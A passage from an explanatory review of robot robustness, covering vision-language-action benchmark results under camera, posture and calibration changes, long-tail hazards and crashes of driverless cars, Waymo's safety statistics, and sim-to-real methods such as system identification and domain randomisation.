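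They also tested whether the models use their instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on one set of LIBERO tasks, and its success fell substantially only on the set with long tasks. They then changed instructions to name a different goal, such as "pick up the tomato sauce" instead of "pick up the alphabet soup", with both objects in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

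Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change in the study. In light of these tests, this relatively small drop is not good evidence that the models understand language fairly well, because rewording would also have no effect on a model that ignores its instruction.

### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on all seven types of change, one type at a time. They varied the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of objects. The success rates of four of the models, in per cent, show how much the type of change matters:

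| Model | Original tasks | Camera | Starting posture | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

These models are less than three points apart on the original tasks, but up to 55 points apart with a new camera viewpoint. One of the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as the fixed camera, and the other uses only the fixed one. They perform almost equally on the original tasks, but the version with the wrist camera does much better when the fixed camera is in a new position, because the wrist camera still has its usual close-up view. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera's image, three models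 with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. Success fell almost to zero when both images were black.

Camera changes probably do more harm than background changes because the policies learned to turn positions in the image into arm movements. If the camera moves, the same object appears somewhere else in the image and the arm reaches for the wrong place. A new starting posture causes trouble because it puts the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover at the first step, before the policy has made any error.

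Some later models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) trains a policy to predict future video as well as actions, and gives extra weight to the parts of the video that the robot's actions can change. It reports 98.2% success on the original tasks and 87.8% overall on the changed ones, but only 60.9% with camera changes and 58.4% with new layouts. Other models in its comparison reach about 75% with camera changes.

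ΔWAM's overall score of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus is hard to reconcile with its seven category scores, which average only 83.4%. As Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboSeed*, a LIBERO-Plus total pools all test variants, and some types of change have more variants than others, so a model's total can differ from the plain average of its category scores. But ΔWAM's total is 4.4 points above its average, while the totals of the other models in *ΔWAM*'s comparison range from 2.9 points below their averages to 0.1 points above. If all the models faced the same variants, pooling is unlikely to explain such a difference. On plain averages, the older model π0.5 comes out ahead with 86.5%, although the *ΔWAM* paper ranks it second.

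The same comparison lists π0 twice. The original entry scored 94.2% on the original tasks and 13.8% with camera changes, while a rerun scored 91.3% and 61.0%. This could be underspecification, since two versions of one model did almost equally well on familiar tasks and very differently on unfamiliar ones. But the versions may also have differed in training or test set-up.

A weakness on one benchmark may not show up on another. *ΔWAM* also reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, using a policy trained separately for those tasks. New layouts were the method's weakest category on LIBERO-Plus, but on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus it succeeded in 91.3% of attempts with new layouts and only 19.1% of attempts with camera changes.

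### Changing only the robot's set-up

A robot's own equipment also changes over time, as when someone bumps a camera or the gripper pads wear down. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed only the arm, its cameras and their setup. It tested nine vision-language-action models under eleven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity, with 500 simulated trials per condition and 881,500 in total.

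The mildest level includes turning the fixed camera by 2 degrees or making the arm's movements 5% too large or too small, and the most severe raises these to 25 degrees and 50%. The researchers checked that every condition could be solved, either by one of the models or by a controller that was given the details of the change.

The eight models that ran on all the tasks averaged 93.2% success without any change. Average success fell to 91.4% at the mildest of five levels of change, 84.5% at the second, 76.7% at the third, 59.1% at the fourth and 50.9% at the most severe. These averages weight each kind of change about equally, but some kinds will be more common than others in a real workplace. A robot in a busy warehouse may have its camera knocked every week but never have its table height changed.

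At the middle level, moving the fixed camera to a new position cut success to 44.8%, while noise in the arm's reported position had no measurable effect. To find out why, the researchers ran two further tests on OpenVLA-OFT. When they completely corrupted the position report that the model receives, it still succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on one set of tasks, which suggests that it locates the arm from the images. They then added noise to the controller that moves the joints, so that the arm went to the wrong place, and 2 cm of noise lowered success from 96.0% to 47.0%.

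Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result for the position report in *LIBERO-MOR*. They ran 93,800 trials with seven models and 22 kinds of change. With noise in the reported hand position, the models kept an average of 39.1% of their normal success rate, and the least affected model kept about half. Both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The studies may have used different amounts of noise, or different code to pass the arm's position to each model. Until someone runs both tests on identical copies of a model, it would be unwise to assume that these policies can work without an accurate position report.

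Some faults don't show in the camera image. A *calibration* error between camera and arm, for instance, can make every movement go off at an angle. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had received additional training on the changes from LIBERO-Plus. The extra training raised average success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the fixed camera was moved. It made no real difference with calibration errors (67.3% without the extra training and 66.3% with it) or when the control loop ran at the wrong rate (66.1% and 65.3%). This is only one pair of models, but a plausible explanation is that training on unusual images doesn't teach a policy to control an arm that moves differently from usual.

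The form of a policy's commands seems to matter more for calibration errors. Most of the tested policies command a small movement from the arm's current position, so errors can accumulate from one movement to the next. The model X-VLA instead commands a target position and orientation for the hand. It succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with calibration errors and 97.6% without them. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting any remaining error. But X-VLA's success rate fell to 29.5% when the fixed camera moved, so it is not robust in general.

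All eight models also did worse on the set with the longest tasks than on the other three sets, by 4.9 to 18.4 points at the middle severity. This fits the idea that errors accumulate, though long tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

Chen and colleagues found that the models kept about 48% of their normal success when commands arrived late and about 70% when some commands were lost. Tan and colleagues also saw harm from delay on the real Minitaur. Under motion blur, the models kept 46% of their normal success on average, but individual models ranged from 2% to 69%. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% under mild blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur, so a test with only mild blur would give little indication of the later drop.

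*LIBERO-RIG* tested only one type of arm, in simulation, with one fault per trial. A real installation may have a displaced camera and worn gripper pads at the same time. If two independent faults each left a robot with 82% of its normal success, about the average at the middle severity, both together would leave it with 67%. Faults that made each other worse would leave it with less. For example, a wrist camera can make up for a fixed camera that has moved, but only if the wrist camera's mount is still straight.

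### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions on real robots

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a real two-armed robot, which had to wipe a dish, put a sponge into a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. The team tested each policy with objects in familiar positions, then with the same objects in random positions, and finally with new objects in random positions. Lighting and table colour stayed the same throughout.

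Two of the four policies make the clearest comparison. ACT learned each task from scratch, from 100 or 200 demonstrations. π0 learned from the same demonstrations, but had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of data from several types of robot. Their success rates on two of the tasks, and on average over all four, were:

| Task and policy | Familiar positions | New positions | New objects and positions |
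|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe dish, ACT | 86% | 36% | 12% |
| Wipe dish, π0 | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| Sponge into pot, ACT | 85% | 32% | 10% |
| Sponge into pot, π0 | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Average of four tasks, ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| Average of four tasks, π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |

On the dish and the sponge, the two policies performed almost equally in familiar conditions, but one of them failed two times out of three when the sponge lay somewhere else. A buyer who tested only in familiar conditions would have had no reason to prefer either policy. The researchers report that ACT failed mostly because its movements drifted off course and its attempts to grasp again were unsteady. They attribute this to errors that accumulated while the arms blocked part of the cameras' view.

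Some of the exact figures are doubtful. The paper reports 50 trials per task and condition, so each trial counts for two percentage points, and odd-numbered rates such as 87% and 29% are impossible. But a fall from 86% to 36% is much too large to be a rounding error.

A LIBERO score may also be a poor guide to performance on a different robot. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on LIBERO but averaged 13.0% on these four tasks, even in familiar conditions. It often moved the gripper to roughly the right place and then missed the object by less than a centimetre. The 84-point difference isn't strictly a performance gap, because both the tasks and the robot changed. The comparison with π0 isn't quite even either, because the team trained π0 separately for each task and OpenVLA-OFT on all the tasks together.

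*ΔWAM* also includes real-robot tests. Its policy averaged 0.80 out of 1 for progress on wiping a whiteboard under standard conditions, but only 0.20 with a new background. In LIBERO-Plus, the same method succeeded in 94.1% of attempts with new backgrounds. Each real-robot score averages only three trials, so chance may explain part of the drop. Larger real-robot comparisons exist, such as RoboArena, in which several laboratories test the same policies.

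### Where robots have worked in new places

Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed fourteen robot tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, in *Where Autonomy Works*. For each task, they checked whether anyone had shown *transfer*, meaning that the robot could cope with places or objects it had not trained on. They found that transfer was rare for tasks that involve handling objects. Most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one setting, and they advise against assuming transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it.

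One of their examples is a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key. It turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to the authors that it had trained on those particular locks. If so, it would probably fail with a lock mounted at another angle.

Of the six household tasks, only laundry folding and bedroom tidying had reasonable evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding 50 items it had never seen, in an unfamiliar home. Its tidying robot trained on data from about 104 homes and then did nearly as well in new homes as a version that had trained in them, but it often failed on its first try. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own demonstrations, and companies have little reason to publish results from homes where a robot did badly.

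Success in a new place also doesn't guarantee success with objects in a new condition. Physical Intelligence says its robots have cleaned kitchen counters in unfamiliar homes, but Rivière and Denain found no tests that varied, for example, the amount of dried food on the dishes. For laundry, the company reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, reported 99.4% success over a continuous 24-hour run, but its robot folded only napkins.

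Commercial warehouse robots pick items or unload boxes with more than 99% reliability, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed. Warehouse operators can keep the surroundings stable and arrange them to suit the robots, so the robots need little transfer to new conditions. Robots that mainly need to get from one place to another, such as delivery robots and underwater survey vehicles, operate in more varied surroundings. Rivière and Denain say this is possible because moving around tolerates larger errors than handling objects. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course and correct its path later, but a gripper that is 10 cm off will miss a glass or knock it over. In the bound uTε, u is the harm a single mistake does, which is usually small when a robot crosses a room and can be very large when it handles a glass.

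## Rare and unforeseen events in open environments

A warehouse operator can keep children, dogs and snow away from a robot, but nobody can do that on a public street. A car that drives there for long enough will meet situations that none of its tests contained. Engineers often call these *edge cases*. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is in the world. Koopman's team once found a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction sites.

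### Where new situations come from

Some edge cases are odd in themselves, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen on naval air stations that make road traffic wait for jet fighters to cross. But many more come from combinations of ordinary things. A car at a stop sign on a fixed pole stops and then drives on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed pole may look much like that worker to a camera.

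Such combinations are numerous, since 200 ordinary objects and events can form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Most require no special behaviour, but engineers can't test them all to find the ones that do. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that each rare problem differs in kind from the others, so fixing one won't fix the rest. That is probably too strong for a learned policy, which may cope better with a second flooded street after training on the first.

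Local habits are another source of unforeseen events. Koopman mentions students who race across a busy road from their bus when a class is about to start, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light changes. People also respond to the robot itself. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) considers whether automated cars brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them more often, but finds no sign of this in the data.

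Finally, the surroundings and the software both change after release. Koopman (2025) warns in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. For example, a year of safe driving on a street may not show that a car will be safe there once roadworks begin or its software is updated.

### The arithmetic of many rare hazards

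Koopman argues that fixing edge cases as they come up during driving may never make a car safe enough, because there are so many rare hazards.

Suppose 10,000 kinds of hazard exist, and each arises at random once per million miles on average. The car mishandles every kind until engineers have seen it once, and then they fix it for good. At the start, the car meets a hazard it can't handle every 100 miles. The chance that a given kind has still not come up after m million miles is

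P(unseen) = e^(−m)

After one million miles, this is e^(−1), or about 37%, so roughly 3,679 kinds remain unseen. Together they occur 3,679 times per million miles, or once every 272 miles. The engineers have made 6,321 successful repairs by then, but the distance between dangerous surprises has less than tripled.

| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen | Average distance between unseen hazards |
|---|---|---|
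| 0 | 10,000 | 100 miles |
| 1 million | 3,679 | 272 miles |
| 2 million | 1,353 | 739 miles |
| 5 million | 67 | 14,800 miles |

Progress speeds up later in this example because all the hazards are equally frequent, so they eventually run out. Real hazards differ in frequency, so the common ones turn up first, and the rest are so rare that fixing each one removes very little risk.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each start with one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, every kind has come up about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveal only 1% of them, and fixing that 1% lengthens the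 average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

Early on, the engineers can't tell which of the two cars they have, because both produce surprises at the same rate. They can tell later by whether the same surprises come back. If nobody fixed anything, each car would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first car would keep repeating the same 100, while nearly all of the second car's would be new.

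Statisticians call a distribution like the second car's *heavy-tailed*. Each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they matter. Whether real traffic is like this is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people talked about this "long-tail challenge" without defining it rigorously.

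The example with 10,000 kinds is also optimistic because it assumes that every repair works and that no new kinds of hazard appear. If only four repairs in five work, 45% of the kinds are still dangerous after a million miles, and the car meets one every 223 miles. If 1,000 new kinds appear for every million miles driven, each as frequent as the old ones, the number of unsolved kinds never falls below 1,000, so the car continues to meet a hazard it can't handle at least once every 1,000 miles.

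The example pessimistically assumes that a car mishandles everything it hasn't seen. Many unfamiliar things are harmless if the car slows down or steers around them, and one fix may cover several related hazards. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that vehicles need to be robust to novelty and able to detect when something surprising is happening.

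### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

During a test drive on the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with experimental self-driving software from Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

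The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB findings. At 40 mph, that is a distance of about 100 metres. But the software kept changing its label for her, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a short article on the crash, adds that each new label reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

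The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 metres with immediate hard braking (7 m/s²), so the car could no longer stop in time, but it could have slowed down a great deal. It didn't brake hard because Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking, which they knew behaved erratically. Emergency braking was left to the operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

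The software's designers wrongly assumed that pedestrians would cross at crosswalks, and the test's organisers wrongly assumed that a lone operator would keep watching the road. It did not take a rare event for either assumption to fail. Koopman told the NASA workshop that a pedestrian in the road should be expected, and that the real lesson was to keep the safety driver engaged.

Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, Uber had fixed the software for this one situation, but only after the woman's death.

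### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The crash on October 2, 2023 is a much better example of a rare combination. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car slowed only slightly before hitting her. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated the car under California permits for driving without a human at the wheel. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

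The Cruise robotaxi then drove on with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it didn't make an emergency stop. The woman survived with injuries.

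The car was designed on the false assumption that it would still understand its surroundings after a crash. To decide whether to stop or drive on, it needed the very information that the crash had disrupted. A rule of staying put after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging even if the car did not know where she was. The same rule would work in many other accidents that nobody has listed, which weakens the case that engineers must discover hazards one at a time. It also has risks, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash.

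California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024) reports that many Cruise leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24% of its workforce. His analysis relies on Exponent's work and a law firm's report, both of which Cruise commissioned.

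### Waymo and stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are common in American cities, so how driverless cars handle them is less a measure of how they cope with rare hazards than of whether repairs work. A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on and off, and other drivers have to wait. Waymo had run a driverless taxi service since 2020, so its cars had already driven in traffic for years. Yet Texas officials counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses after the 2025 school year began, CBT News reports.

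The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. Waymo updated the software in all its cars by November 17, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The Austin school district said violations continued after the updates. On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), and a further incident followed two days later. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation, which was still open in September 2026.

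Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that none of the incidents involved a collision, that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and that the update had "meaningfully improved" their performance. The cars could have improved and still committed further violations. Checking the claim of improvement would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, which a count of violations doesn't include.

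Whatever the cause, the update did not solve the problem, and Koopman says the same of the recall in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Elsewhere he speculates that the fault may lie with software that learns the whole task of driving in one network. Such software can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may be hard to find training data that will correct a behaviour it has wrongly learned. The meaning of a stop sign on a bus also depends on whether the arm is out or folded back, so a car can recognise both the bus and the sign and still do the wrong thing.

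### The last flight of Ingenuity

NASA built Ingenuity, a small helicopter, to make five test flights on Mars in 30 days. It flew for almost three years before severely damaging its rotor blades on its 72nd flight, on January 18, 2024, according to AVweb's *NASA's Interplanetary Accident Probe* and NASA.

The Ingenuity helicopter navigated by tracking visual features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain. On Flight 72 it was over steep sand ripples with almost nothing to track, so the navigation system had too little information. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, calls this the most likely of several explanations that fit the data. SpaceNews quotes him as saying that steep slopes may also have contributed.

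The assumption that the ground would have enough texture held for 71 flights. But a flight over pebbles is almost no evidence of how a flight over bare sand will go, so the long run of successes was weaker evidence than it seemed. The hazard was not unforeseen in the way the Cruise crash was, since the engineers had designed for a particular kind of ground and the helicopter had left it. The mission had far outlasted its original plan by then, and staying over pebbles would have meant exploring less.

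### The safety record of driverless cars

These four cases show how driverless cars and other robots can fail in rare or neglected situations, but not how often they do. To estimate that for driverless cars, researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. So far, Waymo, the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, has had much lower crash rates than human drivers.

The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies must report much smaller bumps than human drivers usually do, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the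 crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A year earlier, Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase over the human benchmarks in any of eleven crash types. Waymo's online figures, which use the same methods, now run to June 2026.

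| Data | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% | 60–76%* |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85%* |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99%* |

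The intervals with an asterisk are simple calculations from the crash counts. They assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

These intervals account only for chance, but the estimated reduction also depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes.

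Results also vary between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes, which doesn't contradict the IIHS result because the two figures measure different outcomes over different periods.

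Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a driverless car on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure. Using federal crash reports, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the lower crash rate.

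Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's newer data, front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of all injury crashes. Most of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have may therefore be ones in which another driver hits them, and handling edge cases better would prevent only some of these.

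The comparison has limits. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas and include no freeway driving or appreciable snow, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The company also suspends service in some storms, as it did in San Francisco, while human drivers can stay on the road. The human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to outperform, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

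### Low crash rates and heavy tails

Waymo argues that its cars now drive so much that many challenging situations come up regularly, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle them. This is a good answer to the example with 10,000 hazards, each of which would have arisen about 271 times in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. But it doesn't rule out a heavier tail, where more of the risk comes from rarer hazards. If a kind of hazard arises once per billion miles, there is a 76% chance that Waymo's cars have never encountered it.

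But engineers can measure the total danger from hazards without seeing every kind, so a heavy tail that makes a car hard to improve need not make its average risk hard to measure. In a billion miles, Koopman's second car meets only 1% of its possible kinds of surprise, but that is still about 1,000 surprises, which is plenty for estimating the overall rate. Even at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, Waymo's cars had a crash with serious injury or death about once in 31 million miles, including crashes from hazards that nobody had thought of.

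The estimate applies to the software, streets and weather with which the cars drove those miles. About 79% of the miles date from February 2025 or later, so most were driven with recent software, though the cars have changed since and will keep changing. On freeways or in heavy snow, the cars would face hazards they did not encounter in those miles.

The system that produced this record also includes people. Waymo's cars can signal remote staff for help in unusual situations, and Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. He thinks such services will need remote staff for a long time. The risk per mile could rise without any change in the software if the fleet grew faster than its support staff.

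Per-mile averages also give little information about events that affect many cars at once. In an emergency, cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. Koopman's examples of such events are hurricanes, earthquakes and power failures. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco left many Waymo cars blocking the streets, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

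## Training and control methods for conditions not seen in testing

Engineers can't list every condition a robot will meet, so they also try to prepare it for conditions they haven't tested. They can correct the simulator, train the policy in many simulated worlds, have the robot estimate conditions as it moves, use feedback to cancel disturbances, or collect training data in more places. The robots that have done best in the field generally use several of these methods together.

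### Fitting the simulator to the robot

In *system identification*, engineers send a series of commands to the real robot and record how it moves. They then play the same commands in the simulator and adjust its parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays, until the two motions differ as little as possible:

ξ̂ = the ξ that minimises Σ ‖ s_t^sim(ξ) − s_t^real ‖², summed over the recorded time steps t

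The result, ξ̂, is one set of values for the simulator in which the policy will train.

The recording must be varied enough for an engineer to tell the parameters apart. Suppose a cart accelerates at 1.5 m/s² under a push of 10 N. Either a 5 kg cart with 2.5 N of friction or a 6 kg cart with 1 N would do that. Under a push of 20 N, the 5 kg cart would accelerate at 3.5 m/s² and the 6 kg cart at about 3.2 m/s². An engineer who recorded only gentle pushes could choose the wrong mass and friction and get fast movements wrong. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many teams now repeat the fitting with new data from each round of real tests. This helps because a newly trained policy often moves the robot in ways that earlier recordings don't contain.

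Fitting can't supply an effect that the simulator's equations lack. No value for an arm's mass will make a rigid simulated arm bend. Engineers can instead train a *residual model*, a neural network r that predicts the simulator's error from the current state and action. The corrected simulator then computes

s_(t+1) = f_sim(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)

The earlier cart moves 46 cm, but the original simulator f_sim predicts 50 cm, so r should learn to output −4 cm. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the air forces on fast quadrotors and for a soft, air-driven arm. Some teams correct the command instead, with a network that converts each action the policy would take in simulation into a real action with the same effect.

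These corrections are reliable only near the recorded data, which is why policies could exploit the learned ANYmal simulator. Collecting the data can also be difficult. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may require torque sensors the robot doesn't have, or a policy that already partly works.

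### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation accepts that some parameters will remain uncertain. Before each simulated attempt, the software draws a set of parameters ξ at random from a distribution p that the engineers chose. Training then adjusts the policy's weights θ to achieve

max over θ of E [ J(π_θ; ξ) ], averaged over worlds ξ drawn from p

where J is the expected return in one world. The hope is that the real world resembles one of these worlds closely enough for the policy to work there.

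A policy can have a high average success rate and still usually fail in rare conditions. Suppose 90% of the simulated floors are dry and 10% are icy. A fast policy succeeds in 98% of attempts on dry floors and 20% on icy ones, while a careful policy succeeds in 88% on both. Domain randomisation favours the fast policy because it maximises average performance, and the fast policy averages 90.2% against 88% for the careful one.

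Engineers can optimise for the worst case instead:

max over θ of min over ξ in Ξ of J(π_θ; ξ)

Here Ξ is the set of worlds the policy has to handle, and the probability of each world no longer matters. This objective favours the careful policy. But if Ξ includes a floor so slippery that no policy can stand on it, all policies have the same worst case and the objective can't distinguish them. *Adversarial training* approximates the worst case by training a second agent to push the robot off balance while the robot's policy learns to resist.

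### Choosing what to vary and how much

*GzDRL* (2026) tested randomisation on a small example, balancing a pole on a simulated quadrotor. It trained one policy with fixed physical properties and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% in either direction. The second policy earned less reward during training (398 against 428) but more in 1,000 simulated test episodes with varied properties (643 against 440). The test varied the same properties as the second policy's training, so it doesn't show how either policy would handle an unfamiliar effect.

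A range that is too narrow may leave out the real robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains that a very wide range can make a policy slow or imprecise even on a robot that matches the simulator exactly, because the policy favours actions that are safe in every simulated world. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for vehicle drivetrains and adds that a wider range makes learning harder. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large variations could make training diverge, so the researchers widened the ranges gradually after the policy reached a certain success rate. Automatic domain randomisation widens each range whenever the policy performs well enough within the current one.

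The values must also be realistic in combination. Friction on an object is at least as strong when it is at rest as when it slides. If software draws both values independently from one range and then lowers the sliding value wherever it is too high, the two will be equal on about half of all simulated floors. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing the sliding value first and then a resting value at least as high. The same team found that randomising the motor controller settings had no clear benefit on the real bicycle, so more randomisation doesn't always help.

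Theory gives little guidance on the right range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites an upper bound on the performance loss after uniform randomisation. The bound grows in proportion to N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates from 10 to 20 raises it about tenfold, though the real loss may be far smaller. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds also assume that the robot chooses from a finite list of actions, while most robots can command any torque or angle within their limits.

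*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important parameters first and randomising those that remain uncertain. Engineers should then test the policy on parameter values not used in training. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a related approach, which uses recordings from the real robot to concentrate the randomisation on plausible parameter values.

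Engineers randomise images as well as physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares five visual and spatial changes used in training vision-language-action models. Varying the camera position and the table height improved real-world success more than varying the background, the lighting or the distracting objects on the table. Varying all five worked best. The benefit of varying the camera position fits the results of LIBERO-Plus, where moving the camera caused large losses in performance. In *LIBERO-RIG*, however, training on varied images didn't help with calibration errors.

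### Effects the simulator leaves out

As with the six-legged robot's static friction, randomisation can't vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. Cha and colleagues explain why by rewriting the equations of motion. Changing a simulated robot's mass, friction or motor strength has the same effect as adding torque to the joints of the unchanged robot. The simulator's equations determine which torques these changes can produce. If the equations include no joint springs, no setting will produce the torque of a spring.

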